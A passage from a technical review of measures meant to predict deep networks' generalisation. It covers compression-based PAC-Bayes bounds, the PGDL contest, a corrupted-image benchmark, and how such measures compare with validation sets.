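The last two rows show a weakness in the score. The correction for depth never changes the order of equally deep networks, yet the two versions score 65.5 and 0.857. The score therefore depends heavily on how one writes a measure, which doesn't affect sign-errors or rank correlations. A fairer version might divide the variation among networks with equal errors by the variation among networks with different errors.

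A low score alone doesn't make a measure useful either. The parameter count has a perfect score because it can't change when the design is fixed. Zhang and Louis also treat stability as necessary but not sufficient.

### How training can inflate the weights of an unchanged function

Dinh and colleagues showed that one can rescale a trained network's weights without changing its function. People may not rescale networks this way in practice, but Zhang and Louis produced a similar effect through training itself, in networks whose normalisation layers make the output independent of the overall size of the weights.

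The argument is easiest to follow for plain gradient descent with weight decay:

1. Multiplying all the weights w by a positive number c leaves the function, and so the loss, unchanged.
2. The gradient at the enlarged weights is therefore 1/c times the original gradient. If the weights are ten times larger, a change of the same size has only a tenth of the effect.
3. To turn the enlarged weights by the same angle, a step must be c times as long. Because the gradient is also c times smaller, the learning rate must be c² times as large.
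4. In ordinary training, weight decay multiplies the weights by a number α slightly below 1 at every step, before the gradient step. A second run can leave out this shrinking. Its weights then become larger than those of the first run by a further factor of 1/α at every step.
5. If the second run's learning rate also grows by a factor of 1/α² per step, steps 2 and 3 ensure that its weights always point in the same direction as those of the first run. Both runs therefore compute the same function at every step.

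Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the weight decay is 0.0005, so α = 1 − 0.00005. After 100,000 steps, the second run's weights are about 148 times as large as the first's, and its parameter norm is about 22,000 times as large. The two networks make the same predictions on every input.

The full theorem also covers momentum and allows the learning rate to grow much faster. Zhang and Louis tested it on MNIST with a fully connected network that had normalisation after each hidden layer. As they made the learning rate grow faster, path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while test error stayed close to 10%.

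This is a decisive objection to measures computed from the raw weights of such networks. It is weaker against the two large comparisons, where the researchers merged batch normalisation into the preceding weights before computing the measures. Batch normalisation divides a layer's signals by a number that grows in proportion to the layer's weights, so merging should cancel the growth. The changes caused by switching from SGD to Adam are a more practical concern, because people often make that switch.

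### Measures that can't tell easy data from hard data

The PAC-Bayes measure with the parameter norm is steadier than path norm, but it is the measure that gave Zhang and Louis nearly identical values for three image collections of increasing difficulty. The collections were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the values stayed close together at every training-set size, although the true errors were far apart and fell fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10. The marginal-likelihood bound, which ranked the collections correctly, also reproduced the differences in how fast the errors fell. (The researchers computed it on versions of the data with only two classes.)

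Shuffling pixels is another way to make data harder. If one applies the same shuffle to all images, each image still contains all its information, but neighbouring pixels are no longer next to each other, which a convolutional network relies on. If one shuffles the training and test images independently, nothing useful carries over from one to the other. These are the results for ResNet-50 trained on 10,000 MNIST images:

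| Images | Optimiser | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound | Path norm | PAC-Bayes with parameter norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SGD | 2.2% | 10.1% | 2,980 | 15.4 |
| Original | Adam | 1.6% | 10.1% | 0.17 | 4.5 |
| Same shuffle | SGD | 6.0% | 17.0% | 3,375 | 13.5 |
| Same shuffle | Adam | 4.6% | 17.0% | 0.016 | 4.1 |
| Independent shuffles | SGD | 46.0% | 50.4% | 117 | 13.8 |
| Independent shuffles | Adam | 43.7% | 50.4% | 0.081 | 4.2 |

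The marginal-likelihood bound rises with test error. Path norm and the PAC-Bayes measure are both lower for independently shuffled images than for the originals, although the networks do little better than guessing on the shuffled images. Changing the optimiser affects both measures much more than shuffling the images does.

A fully connected network treats all pixels alike, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way should make no difference. Its test error stayed at about 3% and its marginal-likelihood bound at 14.2%. When each image was shuffled independently, the error rose to about 49% and the bound to 53.2%.

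#### What the marginal-likelihood bound ignores

By construction, the bound does not depend on the optimiser, the learning rate or the length of training, so its stability when these change is not evidence in its favour. On Dziugaite and colleagues' test, its sign-error would be exactly 50% for every change of learning rate.

Zhang and Louis accept this limitation, and also that the bound cannot reflect feature learning, and use the bound only as a reference point. If the bound stopped tracking test error on a task where feature learning matters, but a weight-based measure still tracked it, they would count that in favour of the weight-based measure.

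They also answer the objection that a good measure should react to the optimiser, because different optimisers can find different functions. They agree that it should react when changing the optimiser affects predictions. Two functions with similar test errors can still differ, so path norm might be detecting a real difference. But that difference doesn't affect the gap, which the measure is supposed to predict.

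### The case that compression bounds already explain generalisation

Others think this search for measures overlooks an existing explanation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that PAC-Bayes theory and a simpler related theory account for the puzzling behaviour in the random-label experiment. A model can be flexible enough to fit noise and still tend towards simple solutions when they fit the data. Wilson's example is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that increases with the power. It can fit pure noise exactly, but when the data follow a simple curve, its fit is close to that curve.

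The relevant theorem gives every possible function h a probability P(h), fixed before anyone sees the data. With a confidence of 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

generalisation error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The proof divides the permitted risk of failure, δ, among the functions in proportion to P(h). A function with a larger share needs a smaller safety margin. If P(h) is high for functions with short descriptions, a network that fits its training data and compresses to a small file must generalise well. The size of any compressed file gives a valid limit, so there is no need to find the shortest description.

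*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) was the first work to obtain meaningful limits in this way for networks and datasets of practical size. The paper itself describes the limits as far from tight. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, improved on them by making the network compressible from the start:

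1. Choose random starting weights and a random set of directions in which the weights can move. A short program can regenerate both, so they add almost nothing to the description.
2. Train only the distances moved in these directions. There may be a few thousand of these numbers instead of millions of weights.
3. Round each number to one of a few values, and train the values too.
4. Store the result with a code that uses fewer bits for the more common values.
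5. Repeat with different numbers of directions and keep the lowest bound, adding a few bits to pay for the choice.

For MNIST, the best compressed network took up 0.38 KB, or about 3,000 bits. With 60,000 training images, the formula above adds about 13 percentage points to the training error. Lotfi and colleagues used a tighter formula and got a total limit of 11.6%.

#### Two kinds of prior

The published limits depend greatly on whether the prior, the distribution P, uses any training data:

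| Dataset | Error from guessing | Limit, prior without data | Limit, prior based on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

To build a prior from data, one trains a network on part of the training set and gives high probability to networks close to it. One then trains further on the rest of the training set and applies the theorem to that data. This is legitimate, but Lotfi and colleagues found that the second stage changed the network very little. The limit was therefore essentially the first-stage network's error on images it hadn't trained on, plus a margin for sampling noise. Such a limit shows that the first stage worked but doesn't explain why, so they consider only the limits in the middle column informative about generalisation.

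Wilson cites the 16.6% error bound for CIFAR-10 as surprisingly tight, without mentioning that it relies on a data-based prior. Without such a prior, the bound is 58.2%. That is far below the 90% error from guessing, so it proves that some learning carries over to new images, but well-tuned networks get only about 6% of CIFAR-10 images wrong.

#### What compression does account for

The bounds depend on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the bound on error was 100% for any number of directions, because no network that fit the labels could be stored in a small file. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* includes a proof that no network can both be compressible and fit random labels. Intuitively, such a network would be a short description of the labels, and random labels almost never have one.

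They also compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. On ordinary images, the convolutional network compressed better and its limit was lower. After they shuffled the pixels, it lost this advantage and its limit was the higher of the two. A measure should respond to a change in the data in this way, and several weight-based measures don't.

Wilson also answers some common objections. The theorem applies to ordinary trained networks as well as to networks with random noise in their weights. Although weights are continuous in theory, the theorem covers real networks because a computer stores each weight with a finite number of digits. Compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, so in Wilson's view the limits describe realistic models. More recent limits for language models with billions of weights don't rely on this kind of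 compression.

#### The reply from the fragility audit

Zhang and Louis recomputed the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues with training sets of different sizes. Their first objection is that the compressed network makes many errors on its own training data. This training error rose towards the test error as the training set grew, so the bound was close to the compressed network's true error largely because the training error was already high. The puzzle is why ordinary networks, which make almost no training errors, generalise.

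The published ImageNet result supports this objection. The best compressed network took up 46.3 KB, which by the simple formula adds about 32 percentage points to the limit on error. The total limit is about 94%, so training error must account for at least 60 points. The compressed network therefore gets most of its training images wrong, which makes it a poor stand-in for a network that fits them all.

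The second objection is that the complexity term, which reflects the size of the compressed file, hardly changed with the amount of data on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis conclude that it doesn't capture how difficult the task is. This is less convincing, because they kept the number of directions fixed within each experiment. A file of 3,500 rounded numbers is roughly the same size however many images the network was trained on. The original method chooses the number of directions separately for each task, which is how its complexity term is meant to adapt. A better test would repeat the audit and let the method choose that number.

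Lotfi and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They say that compressibility implies generalisation but make no claim about the reverse, so a network that compresses badly may still generalise well. Their bounds also favour networks with fewer weights, although larger ones tend to generalise better. Wilson replies that newer bounds can become tighter as networks grow. He cites the 2022 paper as part of the evidence, but this is hard to reconcile with the limitations that paper lists.

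Part of the disagreement is about what needs explaining. Wilson wants to know why a network that can fit noise generalises at all, and an upper limit on error well below the error rate of guessing answers that. Zhang and Louis want a number that follows test error as the data and training change. When Lotfi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with small batches and with the whole training set at once, the upper limits on error were 74.7% and 75.3%. They reasonably conclude that the randomness of small batches isn't needed to explain why networks generalise. But limits this loose can't rule out a difference of several points in the actual errors, and a difference that size matters when choosing between two networks.

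## Using a measure to rank models

Someone who has trained fifty networks on the same data usually wants to keep the one that will make the fewest mistakes on new data. For this purpose, a measure only has to rank good networks near the top, even if it doesn't explain why they are good. But it has to do so on a task where nobody knows the test errors yet, because known test errors could be used to rank the networks directly.

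### A contest with hidden tasks

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues ran a contest of this kind, "Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning" (PGDL), at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, which was supposed to be higher for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The program ran on the organisers' server without internet access and was expected to take about five minutes per network. The organisers removed the dropout layers and kept the optimiser secret so that a program couldn't simply look up how a network had been trained.

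| Task | Images | Type of network | What entrants could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | Plain convolutional | Networks and test errors |
| 2 | House numbers | Network in network | Networks and test errors |
| 4 | CINIC-10 | Convolutional, with batch normalisation | Only their own scores |
| 5 | CINIC-10 | Convolutional, without batch normalisation | Only their own scores |
| 6 | Flowers, 102 classes | Network in network | Nothing until the end |
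| 7 | Pets, 37 classes | Network in network, with extra layers | Nothing until the end |
| 8 | Fashion-MNIST | Plain convolutional | Nothing until the end |
| 9 | CIFAR-10, with data augmentation | Network in network | Nothing until the end |

There was no Task 3. A "network in network" is a convolutional design that uses relatively few weights. The listed training settings allow between 32 and 96 combinations per task. Only the last four tasks counted towards the final ranking, and each team had one attempt at them. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), a report on one of the entries, describes these tasks as significantly more complex than the others. It also found that different measures predicted generalisation best on different tasks.

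The networks had all reached almost 100% accuracy on their training images, so ranking them by generalisation gap is essentially the same as ranking them by test accuracy, as *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out.

#### What the scores mean

The organisers scored entries by conditional mutual information, which is how much information a measure gives about the gap when hyperparameters are held fixed, and averaged the scores over the tasks. In *explain the baseline behavior*, a thread on the contest's forum, a participant reported that the organisers' sharpness baseline scored 0.104 on house numbers and 0.005 on CIFAR-10, the public tasks. The program gave the average as 5.46, which is the mean of the two scores multiplied by 100.

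A measure can rank most pairs correctly and still have a low score. If it is equally accurate in every group of networks, a score of 0.104 means that it ranks about 69% of pairs correctly, and 0.005 means about 54%. Ranking 75% correctly gives a score of only 0.19, and 90% gives 0.53.

The rule scores measures by mutual information, which ignores direction. A measure that ranked the networks perfectly on one task and exactly backwards on the next would get the top score on both, but anyone using it to choose a network on the second task would pick the worst one. The organisers also supplied a score that does depend on direction, based on Ψ, the average rank correlation when one hyperparameter varies at a time. They found that the two scores usually agreed closely, but used only mutual information to rank the measures.

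#### The winning entry and its relatives

Natekar and Sharma won the contest. *Gi and Pal Scores* (2021) describes their entry as a combination of two quantities. One is the network's accuracy on blends of training images, each made by averaging two images. The other is the Davies-Bouldin index, which measures how well the network's internal representations of the classes are separated:

(1/k) Σᵢ max over j ≠ i of (sᵢ + sⱼ) / dᵢⱼ.

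Here k is the number of classes, sᵢ is the average distance of class i's examples from their centre, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of classes i and j. For two classes with s₁ = s₂ = 1, the index is 0.5 when their centres are 4 apart and 1 when they are 2 apart. Lower values therefore mean better separation.

Neither quantity uses the sizes of the weights. Accuracy on blended images is close to an ordinary test score, except that the test images are made from the training set. Later work took similar approaches on the PGDL networks. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) tested predictors based on how networks respond to increasingly strong perturbations. The two statistics proposed in *Gi and Pal Scores* were competitive with the winning entry. *Input margins can predict generalization too* describes an even more direct method,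 measuring accuracy on a synthetic test set. This predicts generalisation very well but doesn't connect it to any property of the network.

The entry in eighth place shows why the hidden tasks were necessary. In *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning*, Mežnar and Škrlj (2020) defined seven simple scores, such as the share of confident predictions and the share of weights that had changed a lot. Each score could count positively, count negatively or be left out, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They tried every combination on the data provided and submitted the best one, which used three scores. Two of these came from retraining the network briefly at several learning rates and recording how much its accuracy varied.

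The best of 2,187 candidate combinations will look good on the tasks used to choose it, even if none of them is much use on other tasks. Mežnar and Škrlj were somewhat reassured because the highest-scoring combinations were very similar. But similar combinations share most of their components, so if one did well by chance, the others would too.

### A benchmark with corrupted images

PGDL tested measures on new tasks, but each task's test images came from the same source as its training images. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, a 2026 benchmark by Nakai and others, examines what happens when the test images are of lower quality. The researchers trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the standard test images, CIFAR-10-C (corrupted versions of these images) and CIFAR-10-P (sequences in which an image is gradually perturbed). The main correlations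 for CIFAR-10-P use only one kind of perturbation, random noise.

They used a three-layer convolutional network, a ResNet with 32 layers and a network in network. They trained each network for 100 passes through the data and varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed, as well as depth and width for the network in network. This gave 12,975 trained networks. They computed 40 measures from the original training images and divided them into six families. Two families were new to this kind of comparison:

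- Information criteria are statistical penalties for complexity. The simplest is twice the number of weights.
- Calibration measures compare a network's confidence with its accuracy. If a network is 95% confident on average in a group of predictions but only 90% of them are right, the calibration error for that group is 5 points.

#### Rank correlations

These are the average Ψ values for each family. The first number in each cell is for the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on clean test images, and the second is for the same gap measured on CIFAR-10-C instead of clean test images.

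| Family | Three-layer network | ResNet | Network in network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.054 / 0.034 | 0.126 / 0.101 | −0.016 / 0.172 |
| Gradients | 0.006 / 0.043 | 0.064 / 0.108 | −0.086 / 0.237 |
| Calibration | −0.005 / 0.044 | 0.062 / 0.092 | −0.016 / 0.355 |
| Information criteria | −0.031 / 0.026 | 0.007 / 0.062 | −0.085 / 0.133 |
| Size and outputs | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.008 / 0.016 | −0.013 / −0.113 |
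| Norms and margins | −0.055 / 0.002 | 0.070 / 0.029 | −0.048 / −0.037 |

How well a measure ranked models on clean images was a poor guide to how well it ranked them on corrupted ones. For the network in network, no family of measures had a positive average on clean images, yet calibration measures reached 0.355 on corrupted images. For the same design, the input gradient norm, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in an image, scored −0.121 on clean images and 0.323 on corrupted ones. This makes sense, since a network that is more sensitive to small changes in an image should perform worse on noisy images.

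Sharpness was the most consistent family, but its correlations were weak. The highest Ψ on clean images, averaged over the three designs, was 0.194, compared with 0.516 for the best of the 40 measures in Jiang and colleagues' study. One possible reason for the difference is that the earlier study stopped training at a fixed loss, while this one trained every network for the same number of passes.

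The family averages need careful interpretation because they effectively count some measures twice. The information criterion based on the number of weights ranks networks exactly as the parameter count does, and one of the PAC-Bayes measures in the sharpness family has the same correlations as the parameter norm in every comparison. The measure called "path norm" is a sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms, so its results don't apply to the usual path norm used in earlier studies.

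#### When the ranking reverses

The researchers also measured how much each network's accuracy dropped between clean and corrupted test images. For the ResNet, some measures' correlations with this drop had the opposite sign to their correlations with the clean generalisation gap. Sharpness had an overall Kendall's tau (the rank correlation across all pairs) of 0.45 with the clean generalisation gap but −0.33 with the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. For distance from initialisation, tau changed from −0.58 to 0.59.

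Much of this reversal comes from the learning rate. Among networks that differed only in learning rate, the correlation for the distance from initialisation changed from −0.68 to 0.83. This may be because networks with poor accuracy on clean images have less accuracy to lose. The three-layer network showed no such reversal for sharpness, so the effect also depends on the network's design.

Sign-errors, which count how often a measure predicts the wrong direction of change, also depended on which hyperparameter varied. For the Network-in-Network architecture on corrupted images, many measures did no better than guessing when the learning rate varied, but more were reliable when weight decay varied.

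### Choosing one network

The benchmark also used each measure to pick a single network from a set of candidates with the same design. The researchers scored the choice by its normalised regret:

(gap of the chosen network − smallest gap) / (largest gap − smallest gap).

The gap here is training accuracy minus accuracy on corrupted or perturbed images. If the gaps range from 30 to 50 points and the chosen network has a gap of 33, the regret is (33 − 30)/(50 − 30) = 0.15. Regret ranges from 0 for the best choice to 1 for the worst. The main analysis used only the 9,682 networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less.

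| How the network was chosen | Regret, training loss at most 0.01 | Regret, all networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness under random noise × distance from initialisation | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Input gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Sharpness after one gradient step | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.292 |
| Calibration error | 0.206 | 0.286 |
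| Parameter count | 0.351 | 0.398 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| Loss on clean validation images | 0.435 | 0.370 |
| Parameter norm | 0.581 | 0.328 |
| Distance from initialisation | 0.753 | 0.590 |

The measure in the first row is the largest rise in training loss over several tries at adding random noise to the weights, multiplied by the typical distance that the weights moved during training. That distance alone is the worst measure in the table.

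The differences among the top few rows of the first column may be due to chance. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.084 to 0.188 for the first measure and from 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy, and they would probably be wider if they accounted for the networks that many of the 26 candidate sets share. When five levels of corruption were analysed separately, the regret of the first measure ranged from 0.138 to 0.340, while that of one-step sharpness stayed between 0.049 and 0.138. Each level had only four to ten candidate sets.

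The calibration error probably adds little information beyond the training loss. On training images that a network classifies perfectly, the calibration error is 1 minus the network's average confidence. When the researchers removed the part of the calibration error that training loss and training error could predict, the regret rose from 0.206 to 0.307.

#### Why the smallest gap can be the wrong choice

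*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* warns that the network with the smallest gap need not have the highest accuracy. Consider two networks:

| Network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
| B | 75% | 60% | 15 points |

A measure that predicts the gap perfectly would choose B, which makes 10 more mistakes per 100 corrupted images than A.

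How much this matters depends on the column of the regret table. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A network with an average training loss of 0.01 can therefore get at most 1.4% of its training images wrong. In the first column, then, choosing the network with the smallest gap is almost the same as choosing the one with the highest accuracy on corrupted images, and can lose at most 1.4 points of accuracy.

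The second column lacks this protection because it includes networks that never fitted their training images. Choosing the network with the highest training accuracy gave a regret of 0.469 there, hardly better than choosing at random. The first measure's regret of 0.071 may therefore be so low partly because the measure tends to select badly trained networks, and the 0.132 is more relevant to someone who wants high accuracy.

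### New predictors

*Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (Florindo and Misturini, 2026) proposes a measure based on how the weights change during training. Some theories model these changes as a random process with occasional large jumps, which could help a network escape from narrow minima to wider ones. A number α describes how common the jumps are. When α is 2, the changes follow a bell curve, and smaller values mean more large jumps.

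To estimate α, they record the logarithm of each weight's relative change from one pass to the next and take the Fourier transform φ of the distribution of these values. For the type of distribution they assume,

|φ(u)|² = exp(−2|σu|^α),

where u is the frequency and σ is the width of the distribution. Taking logarithms twice, with a change of sign in between, gives a straight line with slope α when plotted against ln u. For example, if doubling the frequency multiplies −ln|φ|² by 2.83, α is 1.5. Lower values are supposed to go with smaller generalisation gaps.

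These are the Kendall's tau values for their measure and its closest rivals:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier fractal dimension | 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.551 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness | 0.613 | 0.545 | 0.546 |
| PAC-Bayes with parameter norm | 0.369 | 0.676 | 0.516 |
| Inverse margin | 0.473 | 0.657 | 0.386 |

Florindo and Misturini report the highest value on all three collections, but in their table PAC-Bayes with the parameter norm is slightly ahead on house numbers. The experiments also seem small. Kendall's tau can only change in steps that depend on the number of networks, and nearly all the values in the table fit the steps for 29 networks on CIFAR-10, 21 on house numbers and 18 on MNIST. With 29 networks, a useless measure would typically score about 0.13 above or below zero by chance, so a lead of 0.067 is weak evidence.

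Some of the networks were also trained with a new optimiser designed to lower the measure, which makes the comparison less neutral. The measure needs a record of the weights throughout training, so it can't be computed for a network whose owner kept only the final weights.

A different approach is to learn the predictor from examples. Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Leveraging weights signals* for agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error. They trained 3,000 agents on 20 levels each of a platform game called CoinRun and recorded their average reward on 500 new levels. They then trained a second network to predict this reward from an agent's weights, or from simple statistics such as the mean and variance of each layer. Adding the prediction to the training objective produced agents that did better on new levels. Building this kind of predictor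 requires training and testing thousands of agents, and it predicts performance directly instead of the generalisation gap.

#### Language models

The PGDL tasks and the 2026 benchmark contain only image classifiers, so their results may not apply to language models. The closest evidence on text is Bhattamishra and colleagues' finding that film-review classifiers tended to have a larger generalisation gap when replacing words changed their predictions more often. Wilson cites upper bounds on the error of language models with billions of weights, but such bounds don't show which of two models is better.

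A complexity measure also has less to predict in language models than in image classifiers. Image classifiers are usually trained on each image many times and fit it almost perfectly. If a language model is trained on each passage only once, its loss on a passage just before training on it is already a fair estimate of its loss on new text. A large gap between training loss and loss on new text is more likely when a language model is fine-tuned for many passes on a small set of examples. A measure could help there, but it would need to be tested separately, since the rankings changed even between three designs of image classifier.

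### Comparison with a validation set

Instead of using a measure, one can set aside some labelled examples and choose the network that classifies the most of them correctly. Jiang and colleagues' study of 40 measures allows a rough estimate of how many examples this method needs to match a good measure. The best measure, magnitude-aware sharpness, had a slightly higher Ψ than the oracle, which ranked networks by their true gaps with noise of 2 percentage points added. For a network with an error rate of about 15%, a validation set of 320 images estimates that rate with a standard error of 2 points, since √(0.15 × 0.85 / 320) ≈ 0.02.

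So on that test, the best of the 40 measures was about as useful as 320 labelled images. Even this figure overstates the measure's usefulness, because the measure did much worse than the oracle across all pairs of networks. The figure is also too high because a real validation set uses the same images for every network, which cancels some of the noise when comparing two networks.

For CIFAR-10, 320 images are less than 1% of the training set, so losing them would hardly affect training, but someone with only 500 labelled examples would lose most of them. They could choose the settings with a validation set and then retrain on everything, but this requires another training run, and the new network may not behave exactly like the old one. Very small validation sets are also unreliable. Suppose one network is 2 points more accurate than another, and exactly one of the two is right on 10% of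 images. Someone choosing by validation accuracy would pick the better network about 98% of the time with 1,000 validation images, but only about 74% of the time with 100.

A measure doesn't usually save computing time. Running a network on a few thousand validation images is quick, while measuring sharpness requires repeated passes through the training data with altered weights.

A complexity measure could still be worth more than a validation set in a few situations:

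- **Labels are very scarce.** This is the strongest case, but also a poorly tested one, since the large comparisons mostly used thousands or tens of thousands of training images.
- **All the labelled data has already gone into training.** Someone who receives a finished network and its training set has nothing left to hold out.
- **New data will differ from the old in unknown ways.** In the 2026 benchmark, two kinds of sharpness and the input gradient norm chose at least as well as clean validation accuracy. If the type of corruption is known, though, it is simpler to apply it to the validation images and measure accuracy directly.

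Some methods instead estimate accuracy from a network's confidence on unlabelled examples from the new source, but the 2026 benchmark didn't compare them with complexity measures.

How well a validation set works for choosing a model also depends on the metric. In the first column of the regret table, choosing by validation accuracy gave a regret of 0.178, while choosing by validation loss was worse than choosing at random. This is probably because overconfident networks have a high loss on their mistakes, even when they make few.

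### A procedure for choosing and checking a measure

1. Decide which data the network has to work on, and use accuracy on that data as the goal. Compare only networks with nearly equal training accuracy, so that a smaller gap means a higher accuracy.
2. If a few hundred labelled examples can be spared, use them as a validation set. Add any corruptions that are likely to occur in use.
3. Otherwise, choose one or two measures before looking at any results, and write down their settings and whether low or high values should be better. For image classifiers, sharpness and the input gradient norm are reasonable candidates.
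4. Find or train networks on a similar task with known test errors, using the same design and varying the same hyperparameters. Count how often each measure ranks a pair wrongly, separately for each hyperparameter.
5. Compare the results with those of simple alternatives, such as the training loss, the usual rules about dropout and batch size, and a random choice. Drop any measure that doesn't beat them.
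6. Repeat the check on a second task that played no part in choosing the measure. If the direction of the ranking changes, don't use the measure.
7. Rank the new networks and test the top few on whatever labelled examples can be found, even if there are only a hundred. This is too few to separate close rivals, but enough to reveal a very bad choice.
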